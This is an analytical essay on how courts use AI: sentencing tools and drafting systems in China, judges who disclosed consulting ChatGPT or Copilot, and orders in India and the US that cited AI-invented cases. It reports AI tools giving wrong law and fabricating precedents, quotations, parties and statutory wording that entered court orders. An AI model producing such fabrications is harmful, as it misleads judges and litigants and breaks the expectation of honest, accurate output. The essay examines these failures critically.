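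In the data Wu and Lin obtained from Shanghai's prosecution service, cases with AI assistance took 23% less time to complete. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those recommended without it.

The higher acceptance rate may mean that the system helps prosecutors propose better sentences. But the system also assists judges. If the prosecutor and the judge both consult it, they will tend to agree because they have seen the same number, which makes the judge's approval a weaker check than it appears. Prosecutors may also have used the system more often in simple cases, which would go faster and cause less disagreement anyway. An experiment that assigned the system to cases at random could rule out this last explanation.

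The fieldwork supports the worry about shared numbers. Prosecutors who saw the recommendation first found it very hard to move away from it, even when the facts called for a different sentence, an effect known as anchoring. Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an initial opinion before consulting the AI.

That would help the judge, but not the accused, who has already bargained over the prediction. According to Wu and Lin, defence lawyers cannot use the system or challenge how it works, and often do not know that the prosecutor has consulted it. A lawyer who cannot see which earlier cases produced the range of three to five years cannot point out, for instance, that they all involved violence.

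Wang Yijue (2025) argues in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* that accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to just sentences, and fears that a tool meant to assist judges could come to dominate them. A model trained on past sentences can at best reproduce them, so if courts used to punish migrant workers more harshly, an accurate model would recommend harsher sentences for migrant workers too.

### Writing the judgment in Shenzhen

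The judges The Diplomat interviewed in 2019 wanted software that would write judgments. Some courts in Fujian were already using it for batches of similar disputes, such as credit card debts. In June 2024, Shenzhen's courts introduced a far more ambitious system, built on large language models.

The system helps with filing, document review, hearings and drafting. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* reports that the courts soon used it in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases, and that it cut document preparation time from an hour to under five minutes. It can also identify the disputed issues, find precedents and write the reasoning for a judgment.

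Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied the Shenzhen system and found that judges regularly make an initial decision, have the model write reasons to support it, and then revise those reasons. They expect this pattern to last however good the models become, because the judge will still be accountable.

This order keeps the choice of outcome with the judge, and seems safer than showing the judge a recommended outcome at the start. But a judge who has to write the reasons may find that they don't work and change the decision. That is less likely to happen when a model writes them, because it can usually produce some defence of the decision. In the HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu said it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want", which might reduce judges' self-reflection. Liu and Li tested the idea in an experiment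 with real judges and found mixed evidence.

The AI probably also influences judges before they make their first decision. Fu Luqi, a senior Shenzhen judge, told reporters that the system had picked out the key issues in her cases and prompted sharper questions. In one long-running loan dispute, it flagged inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates. She asked about them and resolved the dispute in a single hearing. This is good assistance, since the parties could answer her questions in court. But the model had helped determine what she asked about before she reached a view.

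#### Three cases a day

Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, according to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The court says dozens more cities will now get the AI system.

The size of the gain depends on the starting point. Zheng's figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024, which would make the increase about a half. Newsgd reports 1,173 judges and more than 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each, which would make it about a quarter. The two sources may be counting different things, such as cases received and cases closed. The figures also come from the court that built the system, and without a comparison group, the software's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in the court.

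A judge with 744 cases a year and about 250 working days handles about three cases a day, which leaves less than three hours to read each file, hold the hearing and write the judgment. Many cases are simple debt disputes that take far less time. But if a court responds to faster drafting by giving judges more cases, they can't use the time saved to check the drafts. A better measure of success would be how often judges substantially changed a draft and how often higher courts overturned the result.

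Accounts from elsewhere suggest that the final check can take little time. *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace* (Leng, 2025) describes a Hangzhou case in which the judge read the file and the system's analysis, held a 20-minute hearing and reached a verdict. A language model drafted the judgment, which the judge reviewed and signed. *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, features a judge who generated over 70% of a draft with one click. State media chose both examples to show the technology at its best, and neither account shows how much of the draft the judge changed.

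Shenzhen's system also lets supervisors see more of a judge's work. Zhao Juhua, president of the city's intermediate court, says that judges make the rulings and are responsible for them. He also praises the system for making the process traceable and setting out clear accountability for supervision. The record could show whether a judge reviewed a draft carefully, but it could also show a court leader how often the judge disagreed with the software.

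### The Supreme People's Court's own model

In November 2024, the Supreme People's Court introduced Faxin, a language model for judges and the public. The platform had gathered 320 million pieces of legal data by its launch, according to China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024). Its sources include published judgments, a database of selected cases and an internal service that answers court staff's legal questions, as Sprick explains.

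A model that draws on official sources should be less likely to repeat nonsense from the web, and it would give judges across the country the same starting point for research. Any omissions would also be shared nationally, so if the selected cases left out a line of lenient decisions, a judge in any province might miss it.

The selection is also political. The Court's publishing house advertises that its content checks keep the model to a "correct political orientation", so consistency includes conforming to the Communist Party's values as well as treating similar cases alike. Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that "fairness", "bias" and "transparency" also mean very different things in Chinese and common-law courts.

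Sprick could find no public results for Faxin on LawBench, a set of tests for Chinese legal AI. Other models did remarkably well at predicting sentences but much worse at citing the right article of law or applying it. Newer models may have closed the gap. Where it remains, a judge could receive a plausible sentence based on a poor legal argument and be unable to detect the problem from the proposed sentence length alone.

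### Pilots and national practice

China's rules on supervising sensitive cases and searching for similar ones are national, but most of the platforms are local, so a showcase project may not reflect practice across the country. Yibin's platform covers one city, including its lower courts, Jiangxi's covers a province, and 206 is a Shanghai system. In April 2024, the Supreme People's Court began piloting an AI system from Zhejiang in six provinces and cities, aiming to extend it nationwide.

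According to a 2023 report on court technology that Sprick quotes, more than 97% of courts nationwide had systems that automatically recommend cases, 98% used generative AI and 91% used smart sentencing tools. The generative AI figure probably includes older software that fills in templates, since it predates both Shenzhen's system and Faxin. All three figures are percentages of courts, so a court where two of fifty judges use a sentencing tool could count the same as one where all of them do.

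Local reports give reasons to expect such gaps. Jiangxi's High Court found that some of its lower courts had made little effort to use its platform, and that awareness of it was low. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China’s Smart Court Systems* reviewed the 2020 national report and concluded that there was no typical smart court, though technology was increasing supervision overall. *Smart Court Reform*, a chapter of Papagianneas's thesis, attributes the variety to China's way of making policy, in which central authorities set the principles and local courts experiment with the details, so technical and legal standards differ from place to place.

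Shanghai's "digital court" project began in 2023 with supervision, by flagging defects in cases, according to a tender document for the project. The new phase, which covers every level of the city's courts, would add tools that give judges information and help them handle cases. Judges therefore first encountered the system as a check on their work, which may affect how freely they reject its advice. Training could help them reject it more freely, but the AI Justice Atlas describes training in the use of AI in China's criminal justice system as neither mandatory nor systematic.

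## Judges who said they had consulted a chatbot

Judges in Shanghai and Shenzhen use AI that their courts chose. In a few other countries, judges have tried a general chatbot on a live case and described this in the decision. These disclosures are valuable because they show what the judge used the chatbot for, which figures on how many courts use AI don't show. In the best documented case, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether courts should grant claims like the one he was deciding.

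### The Cartagena ruling

A single mother in extreme poverty asked her health insurer to waive the fees for her autistic son's therapies and to pay for his travel to them. She then brought a *tutela*, a fast court action that protects constitutional rights. The insurer argued that autism was not in itself a mental disability, so the legal exemption from fees did not cover the boy. A municipal judge ruled for her in December 2022, and the insurer appealed. On 30 January 2023 the appeal judge upheld the decision and copied into his ruling four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers.

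The fullest account is *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, in which Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling. In March 2024, three of the court's staff put the judge's questions to ChatGPT 3.5. One used his exact words, one added that they were a Colombian labour judge, and one added that they were a law student. The table leaves out the answers ChatGPT gave to the self-described student.

| What the judge asked | Answer in his ruling | Same words, March 2024 | As a "labour judge", March 2024 |
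|---|---|---|---|
| Is an autistic child exempt from the fees? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 | It varies by country | It may depend on the disability and the family's finances |
| Should courts grant these claims? | Probably, if the fee harms the child's right to health | It depends on the country's law | Possibly, if the fee obstructs the therapy |
| Is the fee a barrier to care? | Yes, in some cases | Staff forgot to ask | It could be, if the family can't afford it |
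| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes, but with no case named | Possibly, but ChatGPT has no access to case law | Yes, but with no case named |

The judge's first question to ChatGPT was the point on which the insurer had appealed, and part of the answer was wrong. Law 1753 of 2015 is a national development plan, and the rules on exemption are in other texts. The judge wrote that he had corroborated ChatGPT's text before including it, but he either did not look up the statute or looked it up and missed the mistake. A judge's statement that they verified an output is much more useful if it lists what they checked.

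The judge's own reasoning relied on a 2016 Constitutional Court decision about another autistic boy whose family could not afford the fees. He noted that the insurer had not disproved the mother's poverty and concluded that the fees were a barrier to care. He then announced that he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted". ChatGPT's first answer went further than he had, because it exempted every autistic child from the fees, rich or poor.

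### Why the Constitutional Court found no breach

The mother had won, but two Constitutional Court judges and the national Ombudsman asked the court to review the case because no Colombian rule covered chatbots in judgments. A citizen who intervened on the mother's side wanted the court to keep the result but strike out the ChatGPT passage.

The court examined whether the judge had violated due process, particularly the right to a "natural judge", the judge whom the law assigned to the case in advance. It held that this judge must be human. The constitution, for example, requires senior judges to be Colombian citizens and lawyers, which makes no sense for a machine. A decision that AI makes without a judge's own assessment is invalid, however simple the case.

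Under the test the court applied, a judge violates due process by using AI in place of the human reasoning needed to interpret the facts and evidence, give reasons or reach the decision. This is stricter than the authority test, which a judge can pass by signing the decision. Under the court's wording, a judge who chose the outcome without AI but left all the reasons to a chatbot would still violate due process.

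The court accepted the Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT. In its view, he had analysed the law, the precedent and the facts before he consulted the chatbot, and he had not used it to weigh evidence. Its text only supplemented the reasons he already had for his decision.

#### Misuse that left the ruling valid

The court still called his use of ChatGPT improper. He protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data, but he did not fully meet the duties of transparency and responsibility. Copying out the questions and answers was only partial disclosure, because the court's own test showed how much the answers changed with the context a user gave. He also included inaccurate law and asked questions aimed at resolving the case, using a tool that did not specialise in Colombian law.

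According to the Corte Constitucional, judges should use such tools only for descriptive questions. A judge may ask what autism spectrum disorder is, or which sources to consult on autistic children's right to health, but must treat the answer as risky. Judges may not ask how to resolve a case, so the judge's second question, whether courts should grant these claims, was clearly inadmissible.

So a judge can ask a chatbot a forbidden question, publish its false answer and still have a valid ruling, provided that the ruling also contains the judge's own reasoning. This is a weak deterrent, but it was the right result for the boy, who would otherwise have had to wait for another judgment because of something his judge had done openly. The Constitutional Court also extended his paid transport to all his medical appointments.

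#### The twelve criteria

The court set twelve criteria for judges and court staff who use AI:

- transparency, responsibility and privacy
- no replacement of human reasoning, careful verification and human control
- prevention of risks, and equality
- ethical regulation, good practice, continuous monitoring and suitability for the task.

Transparency is the most demanding requirement in practice. The judge must tell the parties about the tool, describe how it works and its limits, and explain why the judge is competent to use it and needed AI at all. The judge must also disclose the data used and its place in the decision. Responsibility includes training, verification and avoiding "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can inspect. Taken literally, that would exclude ChatGPT, although the court also said that banning AI from the courts would be naive.

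The court ordered Colombia's Superior Council of the Judiciary (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura) to publish guidance within four months, which led to the guidelines of December 2024. The Council also summarised the ruling for judges in plain language, listing four ways they could breach their duties: delegating reasoning to AI, hiding its use from the parties, failing to verify its output rigorously, and failing to protect personal data.

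### Had the judge already decided?

The Constitutional Court's finding depended on the order of events, and its evidence for that order was the judge's own ruling and sworn testimony. In the ruling, the ChatGPT passage follows the conclusion. The judge testified that the decision was his own and compared using ChatGPT to searching a library catalogue.

The judgment's layout proves very little about when the judge consulted ChatGPT, because judgments follow a conventional order whatever order the judge thought in. A judge who asked ChatGPT first and then looked for a precedent to support its answer could have written the same document. His testimony is stronger evidence, since he gave it under oath and had been open about using ChatGPT from the start. But he had an obvious interest in the answer, and people don't always know what influenced them.

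The staff's trial in March 2024 could not settle the matter either. It showed that ChatGPT's answers were unstable, but not when the judge had asked his questions.

The merits of the case are better evidence of whether ChatGPT affected the outcome. One judge had already ruled for the mother, a precedent with nearly the same facts supported her, and the insurer had not disproved her poverty. Almost any judge would have upheld the decision without a chatbot, so on the outcome test ChatGPT probably changed nothing, no matter when he consulted it.

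Anyone can also delete the ChatGPT passage and see whether a complete argument remains. In this ruling it does, because the judge's thesis, the constitutional provisions, the 2016 precedent and its application to the boy are all outside that passage. The check works because the judge marked the AI text, and it would fail if a chatbot had secretly written the rest as well. It also shows only that the ruling could stand without ChatGPT, not that the judge decided without it.

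A closer case, with no precedent and equally good arguments on both sides, would need records made at the time. The judge could save a dated note of their provisional view before opening the chatbot, and an appeal court could compare it with the chat log's timestamps and earlier drafts of the ruling. A judge determined to hide something could still ask a chatbot on a private phone first, so the records would mainly protect honest judges, who can currently offer little more than their word.

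Consulting a chatbot after deciding also seems odd. If the judge would have reconsidered had ChatGPT answered that the boy must pay, the decision was still open when he asked. If he would not have, the answers could only make the ruling longer. He said the purpose was to save time on drafting, but his reasons were already complete, and the Constitutional Court warned against unnecessary and superfluous argument. The most sensible use would be to ask for the best case against a provisional view. His questions instead sought support for his view, and the first answer began "Yes, that is correct", as if he had made a statement and wanted someone to agree.

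### A bail order in Punjab and Haryana

Eight weeks after the Cartagena ruling, Justice Anoop Chitkara of India's Punjab and Haryana High Court used ChatGPT in a murder case, *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi Versus State of Punjab and another* (2023). He refused bail to a man in custody over a fatal assault in Ludhiana. Scroll.in's *Punjab and Haryana High Court uses ChatGPT for bail order* quotes the question he asked ChatGPT during the case: "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?"

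The chatbot's answer could support either granting or refusing bail. The Leaflet's *Bail to a person accused of cruel death?* quotes its statement that people charged with cruel violence may count as a danger to the community and a flight risk. LiveLaw quotes its closing statement that they may still get bail if the judge finds neither risk. The answer is also too general to verify usefully, because the question named no country and bail law differs between countries.

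Justice Chitkara's own rule was stricter. He wrote that if a court forms the provisional view that an accused person acted with cruelty, it should ordinarily refuse bail and must give specific reasons to grant it. Verdictum's *Punjab & Haryana HC Turns To AI ChatGPT To Assess Bail Jurisprudence* reports that he then looked at the allegations, injuries and evidence and found a "total lack of mercy". His reasoning centred on what the accused had allegedly done, whereas ChatGPT's answer centred on what the accused might do if released, which suggests that the judge did not take his rule from the chatbot.

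He put the exchange in a section headed "Post-Reasoning" and stated that it was not an opinion on the merits, that the trial court should not refer to it, and that he only wanted to give a broader picture of bail law. The order easily passes the deletion check. As in Cartagena, though, the heading is the judge's own description of when he asked. He reserved his decision on 21 February 2023 and pronounced it on 27 March, and the heading does not show when in those five weeks he consulted ChatGPT.

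If, as the disclaimer said, the chatbot's answer had no bearing on the merits and the trial court had to ignore it, it is hard to see why the judge included it in an order that kept a man in custody. The man could reasonably have wondered whether the answer had counted against him.

### Missing rules in Manipur

A judge in Manipur, in north-eastern India, consulted ChatGPT because the government had not answered his question. Police had removed Md Zakir Hussain from a Village Defence Force, which supports the police in rural areas, after an accused person escaped from custody while Hussain was on duty. *Manipur HC Relies on ChatGPT Research to Reinstate Dismissed VDF Personnel* (Sourav, 2024) reports that the court directed the state's lawyer to explain the procedure for such removals, but the police affidavit left it out. In his order, quoted by Bar and Bench, Justice A. Guneshwar Sharma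 said he was "compelled to do extra research through Google and ChatGPT 3.5".

India Today NE's *Manipur High Court uses ChatGPT to overturn dismissal of village defence force* reports that the research produced a description of the force and its part in local security, and calls the tool's role in the result "pivotal". "Pivotal" is probably too strong. The Hindu reports that the judge found in his order of 8 May 2024 that the police had removed Hussain without a hearing or an inquiry. A court can object to that without a chatbot's help, although the nature of the force may affect what procedure its members are entitled to.

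This use is more troubling than the Punjab one in one respect, because Justice Sharma went outside the evidence to find information he needed. Hussain's lawyer could have corrected a wrong description of the force in the government's affidavit, but neither side could correct an answer they had not seen. The sentence about his research also combines Google and ChatGPT, so readers can't tell which facts came from an identifiable web page and which from a model that might have invented them.

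He could have ordered the government to produce the service rules, or treated its silence as a sign that the police had followed no procedure. He could also have sent both sides the results of his research and invited comments, which would have added a few days to a case already more than three years old.

### Summaries in a British tax tribunal

The British case involved a much narrower request. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, taxpayers in eleven appeals over about £15 million of tax asked the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) to order HMRC, the tax authority, to disclose five categories of documents. Judge Christopher McNall decided the application in August 2025 from the parties' written submissions, without a hearing.

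The judge ended the decision with a statement on his use of AI. He had used Copilot Chat "principally" to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries only as a first draft, and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. He had no general duty to disclose any of this, but thought it appropriate here because this was the first decision in which he had used AI.

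He also explained that the case suited AI because everything he needed was in the written submissions, he had heard no evidence, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. These conditions are a better safeguard than a general promise to be careful, because they limit AI to cases in which the parties wrote the source material and can recognise a bad account of it.

The word "principally" leaves open whether the judge used AI for anything else, and he did not say how he checked the summaries or whether he looked for omissions. The parties learned about the AI from the decision, so they could not correct a summary beforehand, though they could still ask for permission to appeal.

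Judge McNall quoted a higher tribunal's standard, under which a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. This resembles Colombia's replacement test, but it is applied only to the text, and a chatbot can write text that sounds independent. The details of McNall's decision are more convincing evidence of independent judgment than its tone. He noticed that the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. He set out five possible explanations for some missing correspondence, and refused to rely on a parallel case because he had seen only extracts from it. He then narrowed two of the requests to a point between the parties' positions and rejected another outright. Lawyers on both sides could check all of this against the file.

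A UK tribunal judge said he used AI summaries as a first draft, but wrote that he alone weighed the arguments and decided the terms of the order. The Irish Legal News headline, *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*, overstates his account.

### Which question came closest to the decision?

The table ranks the four cases by how close the judge's request came to the issue in dispute, with the closest first.

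| Case | What the judge wanted from AI | When, by the judge's account | What a bad answer could have affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena | The disputed point of law, and whether such claims should succeed | After deciding | The published reasons, which did cite the wrong law |
| Punjab and Haryana | The general law on the main factor, without the facts of the case | After reasoning | Little, unless it made the judge reconsider |
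| Manipur | Information about the force that the government had not supplied | Before deciding | The judge's understanding of the force |
| UK tax tribunal | Summaries of the documents | Before deciding | Which arguments the judge noticed |

The press reports do not quote Justice Sharma's prompt. If he asked the chatbot directly when the police may remove a member, the Manipur case would move up to second place, close to Cartagena.

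The ranking is a poor guide to how much influence AI had. The two judges who asked the most alarming questions say they had already decided, while the two who made modest requests did so before deciding, when an error could still change the result. Colombia's ban on asking a chatbot how to resolve a case would cover the Cartagena judge's second question but not a summary that left out a party's best argument. A court that wants to protect the judge's own reasoning therefore has to consider when the judge consulted AI as well as what the judge asked.

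### The judges who say nothing

All four cases are public because a judge chose to disclose them. In 2024, the Corte Constitucional noted that AI use had come to light only when judges declared it, so there could be many more cases. It urged the Superior Council to find ways of identifying them.

The British timing suggests the same. Judges in England and Wales had official guidance on AI from December 2023 and Copilot Chat from April 2025, yet Irish Legal News described a decision of August 2025 as apparently the first of its kind. It would be surprising if no other judge had used AI for a published decision in that time.

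Judges who disclose that they used a chatbot are also unlikely to be typical. The Cartagena judge taught law, had created an online service counter for his court during the pandemic, and wanted to send society a message about transparency. A judge who pasted in the file, asked for a result and signed it has more reason to keep quiet than one who thinks they used AI responsibly.

Even a modest difference in how willing judges are to disclose their chatbot use could make the disclosed cases very unrepresentative. Suppose 100 judges consult a chatbot, 60 of them after deciding and 40 before. If one in ten of the first group discloses it and nobody in the second group does, the public will see only six cases, all from judges who decided first. The disclosed cases show that a judge can consult a chatbot and still write a decision supported by its own reasoning, but not how many judges do so.

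## Court orders that relied on invented cases

Readers usually cannot detect a judge's undisclosed use of AI unless the AI invents something they can look up. In 2025 and 2026, lawyers in India and the United States found invented precedents, quotations and even parties in orders that courts had already issued. The courts then had to explain where the material came from, and appeal courts had to decide whether an order could stand when part of its support was invented.

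### Six citations in an insolvency order

The Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) gives the most detailed judicial account of such a failure. The bank had lent money to a utilities company, and Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loan. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel. Essel argued that a corporate reorganisation had moved its liabilities elsewhere. On 28 August 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, citing six Supreme Court judgments, and opened the proceedings.

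The appellate tribunal dismissed an appeal by Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, in September 2025 and repeated the list of six cases in its opinion. She then took the case to the Supreme Court, where her lawyer, Madhavi Divan, began by pointing out that the citations were fake and probably came from AI. The judges then looked up all six.

| Case, as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found | Quickest check that exposes it |
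|---|---|---|
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure | The reference belongs to a real case between other parties, and the quoted paragraph does not exist | Look up the reference |
| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India | Real case, invented paragraph | Open the judgment and look for the paragraph |
| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate | No such citation | Look up the reference |
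| V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications | No such citation | Look up the reference |
| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty | Real case, invented paragraph | Open the judgment and look for the paragraph |
| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India | No such citation | Look up the reference |

A clerk with access to a law database could have exposed four of the six citations in a few minutes, but the other two, Everest Kento and Canara Bank, would have passed a quick lookup. Even at five minutes each, checking all six properly would have taken half an hour. The Supreme Court cancelled the order 22 months after the tribunal made it.

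The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had never cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had a reason to say this, since the Court treats citing unverified AI precedents as misconduct by a lawyer, but the Court records no challenge to the affidavit. The Court does not identify the AI tool or who used it.

The judges wrote that the appellate tribunal missed the fake cases because courts trust lawyers about the precedents they cite. That explains little here, because according to the bank no lawyer had cited the fake cases, and the appellate tribunal had trusted another tribunal. It may also have seen no need to look up the cases, since it had its own good reason to dismiss the appeal. The guarantee included a clause that kept it in force if Essel merged with another company.

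#### A rule without exceptions

The judges held that a decision resting on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. They did not ask whether that clause was enough to decide the case. Even "an iota" of invented material is enough to invalidate a decision. They compared invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal in 1984, because the damage is done by the time anyone notices.

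The Court cancelled both tribunals' decisions and sent the bank's application back to the first tribunal, which was to decide it within two weeks if possible. Until then, both sides had to leave things as they stood. The judges expressed no view on who should win. They added that the ruling does not affect legitimate uses of AI and that they intend to adopt AI with a human in the loop at every stage.

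### An order that survived four invented cases

The Andhra Pradesh High Court had been more forgiving in January 2026. In a property dispute in Vijayawada, a trial court had appointed a lawyer, known as an advocate commissioner, to inspect the land and report on it. The defendants asked the court to strike out his report, alleging that he had colluded with the other side and had not taken a surveyor with him. In August 2025 the trial judge refused, holding that those allegations should be examined at trial, and cited four precedents. Both higher courts reproduce one of the citations with the year 1071.

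The defendants' lawyer could not find any of the four cases. Justice Tilhari asked the trial judge for an explanation, which he describes in *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed the cases were genuine, and included them in good faith. After his request, she searched the law journals and official databases and found none of them.

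He accepted her report and upheld her order. In his view, an appeal court should set aside an order over invented citations only if they led the judge to choose the wrong law or apply the law incorrectly. He then cited genuine Supreme Court decisions under which a commissioner's report is only evidence, which the parties can contest and the court can reject.

This resembles deleting the ChatGPT passage from the Cartagena ruling to see whether a complete argument remains. But the Cartagena judge had supplied a real precedent himself, whereas here the High Court had to find the authorities. Justice Tilhari therefore showed that the trial judge's conclusion was legally correct, but not that she had reached it by her own reasoning.

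#### The Supreme Court's response

The defendants appealed again. In an order of 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe of the Supreme Court of India said they were concerned about how the case had been decided, whatever its merits. They wrote that relying on fake judgments was misconduct, not just an error in decision-making. They temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report, brought in the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council, and appointed a senior lawyer, Shyam Divan, to assist them.

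On 26 March the same two judges said in another case that non-existent AI-generated judgments had become a problem of epidemic proportions in India and worldwide, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*. Their July ruling in the insolvency case settled the question raised by the Vijayawada order, which would also be void under that ruling even though the law in it was correct.

LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reports that in October 2026, three months after the ruling, the Supreme Court complained of an "undesirable incident" in one of its own hearings, where the appellants' bundle of precedents allegedly contained fake, AI-generated judgments. One incident is too little to judge the rule by, particularly as the bundle came from a party and not from a court.

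### A restraining order in Mississippi

In July 2025 a US federal judge, Henry Wingate, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, including "critical race theory", and cited sworn declarations by four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

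The state's lawyers reported errors two days later. The court removed the order from the public record, replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date, and refused to restore the first one, calling the mistakes "clerical". The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month, but the order still contained it when the case reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

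On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Judge Wingate had later granted and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate.

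#### What is known about the AI

Nearly all the evidence comes from the judge. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information from the case record, and that someone then published an early draft that had skipped his chambers' usual checks. He explained that "clerical" meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

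That description understates the errors. A court must know what a law forbids to decide whether it is constitutional, so the four invented phrases bear on the central question in the case. The summary of the record also should not have included 11 extra plaintiffs.

The letter establishes that AI helped produce the first order. The invented *Cousins* case in the corrected order probably came from the same draft, but the judge does not mention it. He also does not say whether anyone used AI for the injunction, which is the ruling the Fifth Circuit cancelled. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the appeal opinion, suggested that the lower court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had ignored and manipulated the law. His remark was sarcastic and does not establish who or what wrote the injunction.

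The Fifth Circuit also found that Judge Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, which is an ordinary ground for overturning a decision. The case therefore doesn't show what the panel would have done with an otherwise sound order that contained one invented citation. A third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case.

### An intern's research in New Jersey

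The same week, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), then chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised the complaint from the company's lawyers. They said the opinion attributed to the defendants two statements they had never made, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and reported that judges had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed.

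Someone could confirm that the cited decisions existed and still miss all these errors. The third kind is particularly dangerous because Judge Neals was deciding whether to dismiss the claim against CorMedix, and the opinion treated precedents for dismissing such claims as support for letting them continue.

According to Neals (2025), a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. Chambers policy already banned this, but the policy was unwritten, and the judge has since put it in writing. He removed the opinion a day after the lawyers' letter of 22 July. Four weeks later he issued a new one, which again denied the motion to dismiss. In a footnote, he wrote that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft, but he did not mention that the draft contained false quotations.

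The two judges' letters, written a day apart in different states, share several sentences almost word for word. Both include the line "It was a draft that should have never been docketed". The judges presumably had the same help or saw each other's drafts, so the letters are weaker evidence than two independent accounts.

If the accounts are right, both orders took effect before the judge had finished the final review. They would then fail even the authority test, which requires only that a judge approve the order.

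### The losing side found the errors

| Order | Who could have caught it before release | Who did | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency tribunal, August 2024 | The tribunal | The losing side's lawyer, in the Supreme Court | More than a year |
| New Jersey, June 2025 | The intern, the law clerks or the judge | The losing side's lawyers | 22 days |
| Mississippi, July 2025 | The law clerk, a second reader or the judge | The losing side's lawyers. A news site questioned the invented case, and the appeal judges confirmed it | Two days for the first errors, and within the month for the case |
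| Vijayawada, August 2025 | The trial judge | The losing side's lawyer | Less than six weeks |

Nobody inside the issuing court caught any of these errors, and the table shows no winning party reporting one. The losing side has the strongest reason to read an order suspiciously, and it also knows the facts. For example, the State of Mississippi knew who was suing it, and CorMedix's lawyers knew what their clients had said.

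This protection works badly for people without lawyers, who may have no access to a law database and may assume that a judge's citations are correct. It also fails when the losing side can't afford to appeal. Singh had lawyers and a large sum at stake, but if the Supreme Court's account of her earlier arguments is complete, her side didn't raise the invented cases until the third level of court.

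More senior reviewers can also miss a fake. The Supreme Court of India describes an English case in which a junior lawyer at a prominent firm accepted an invented quotation from a statute, and the supervising partners missed it before the judge caught it.

Both American judges already had software for checking citations, but the drafts reached the public record without going through the usual review. The court office that publishes orders would be a better place for the check. It could refuse any order submitted without a report showing that each cited case exists and contains the words quoted from it. This would have stopped the insolvency order and would probably have stopped the one from Vijayawada, whose judge had no second reader.

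Judge Wingate's new procedure is narrower. A second law clerk reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. Printing the cases should catch invented ones such as *Cousins*, because staff would find nothing to print. It would not catch an invented plaintiff, declaration or statutory phrase, which someone has to check against the case record or the statute.

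Both judges also removed their faulty orders from public view so nobody would rely on them in later cases. But the Fifth Circuit could examine the first Mississippi order only because the state had attached a copy to another motion. Marking such an order "withdrawn" on every page would warn readers just as well and preserve the evidence.

### Should one invented case void an order?

The best argument for automatic annulment is that nobody can reliably work out how an invented case affected a judge's thinking. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked the lawyers whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the ruling. A judge who reads six cases that all point the same way may stop looking for reasons on the other side, and the written order would not show this. Under the Indian rule,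 an appeal court does not have to work out whether the invented cases influenced the judge.

Deterrence is a limited reason to cancel such orders, because the consequences fall mostly on the parties. When the Supreme Court cancelled the insolvency order, the bank had to start again, although according to the appellate tribunal nobody had denied the debt or the default. If the bank's affidavit is true, the bank had done nothing wrong. The tribunal members were embarrassed and had to rehear the application.

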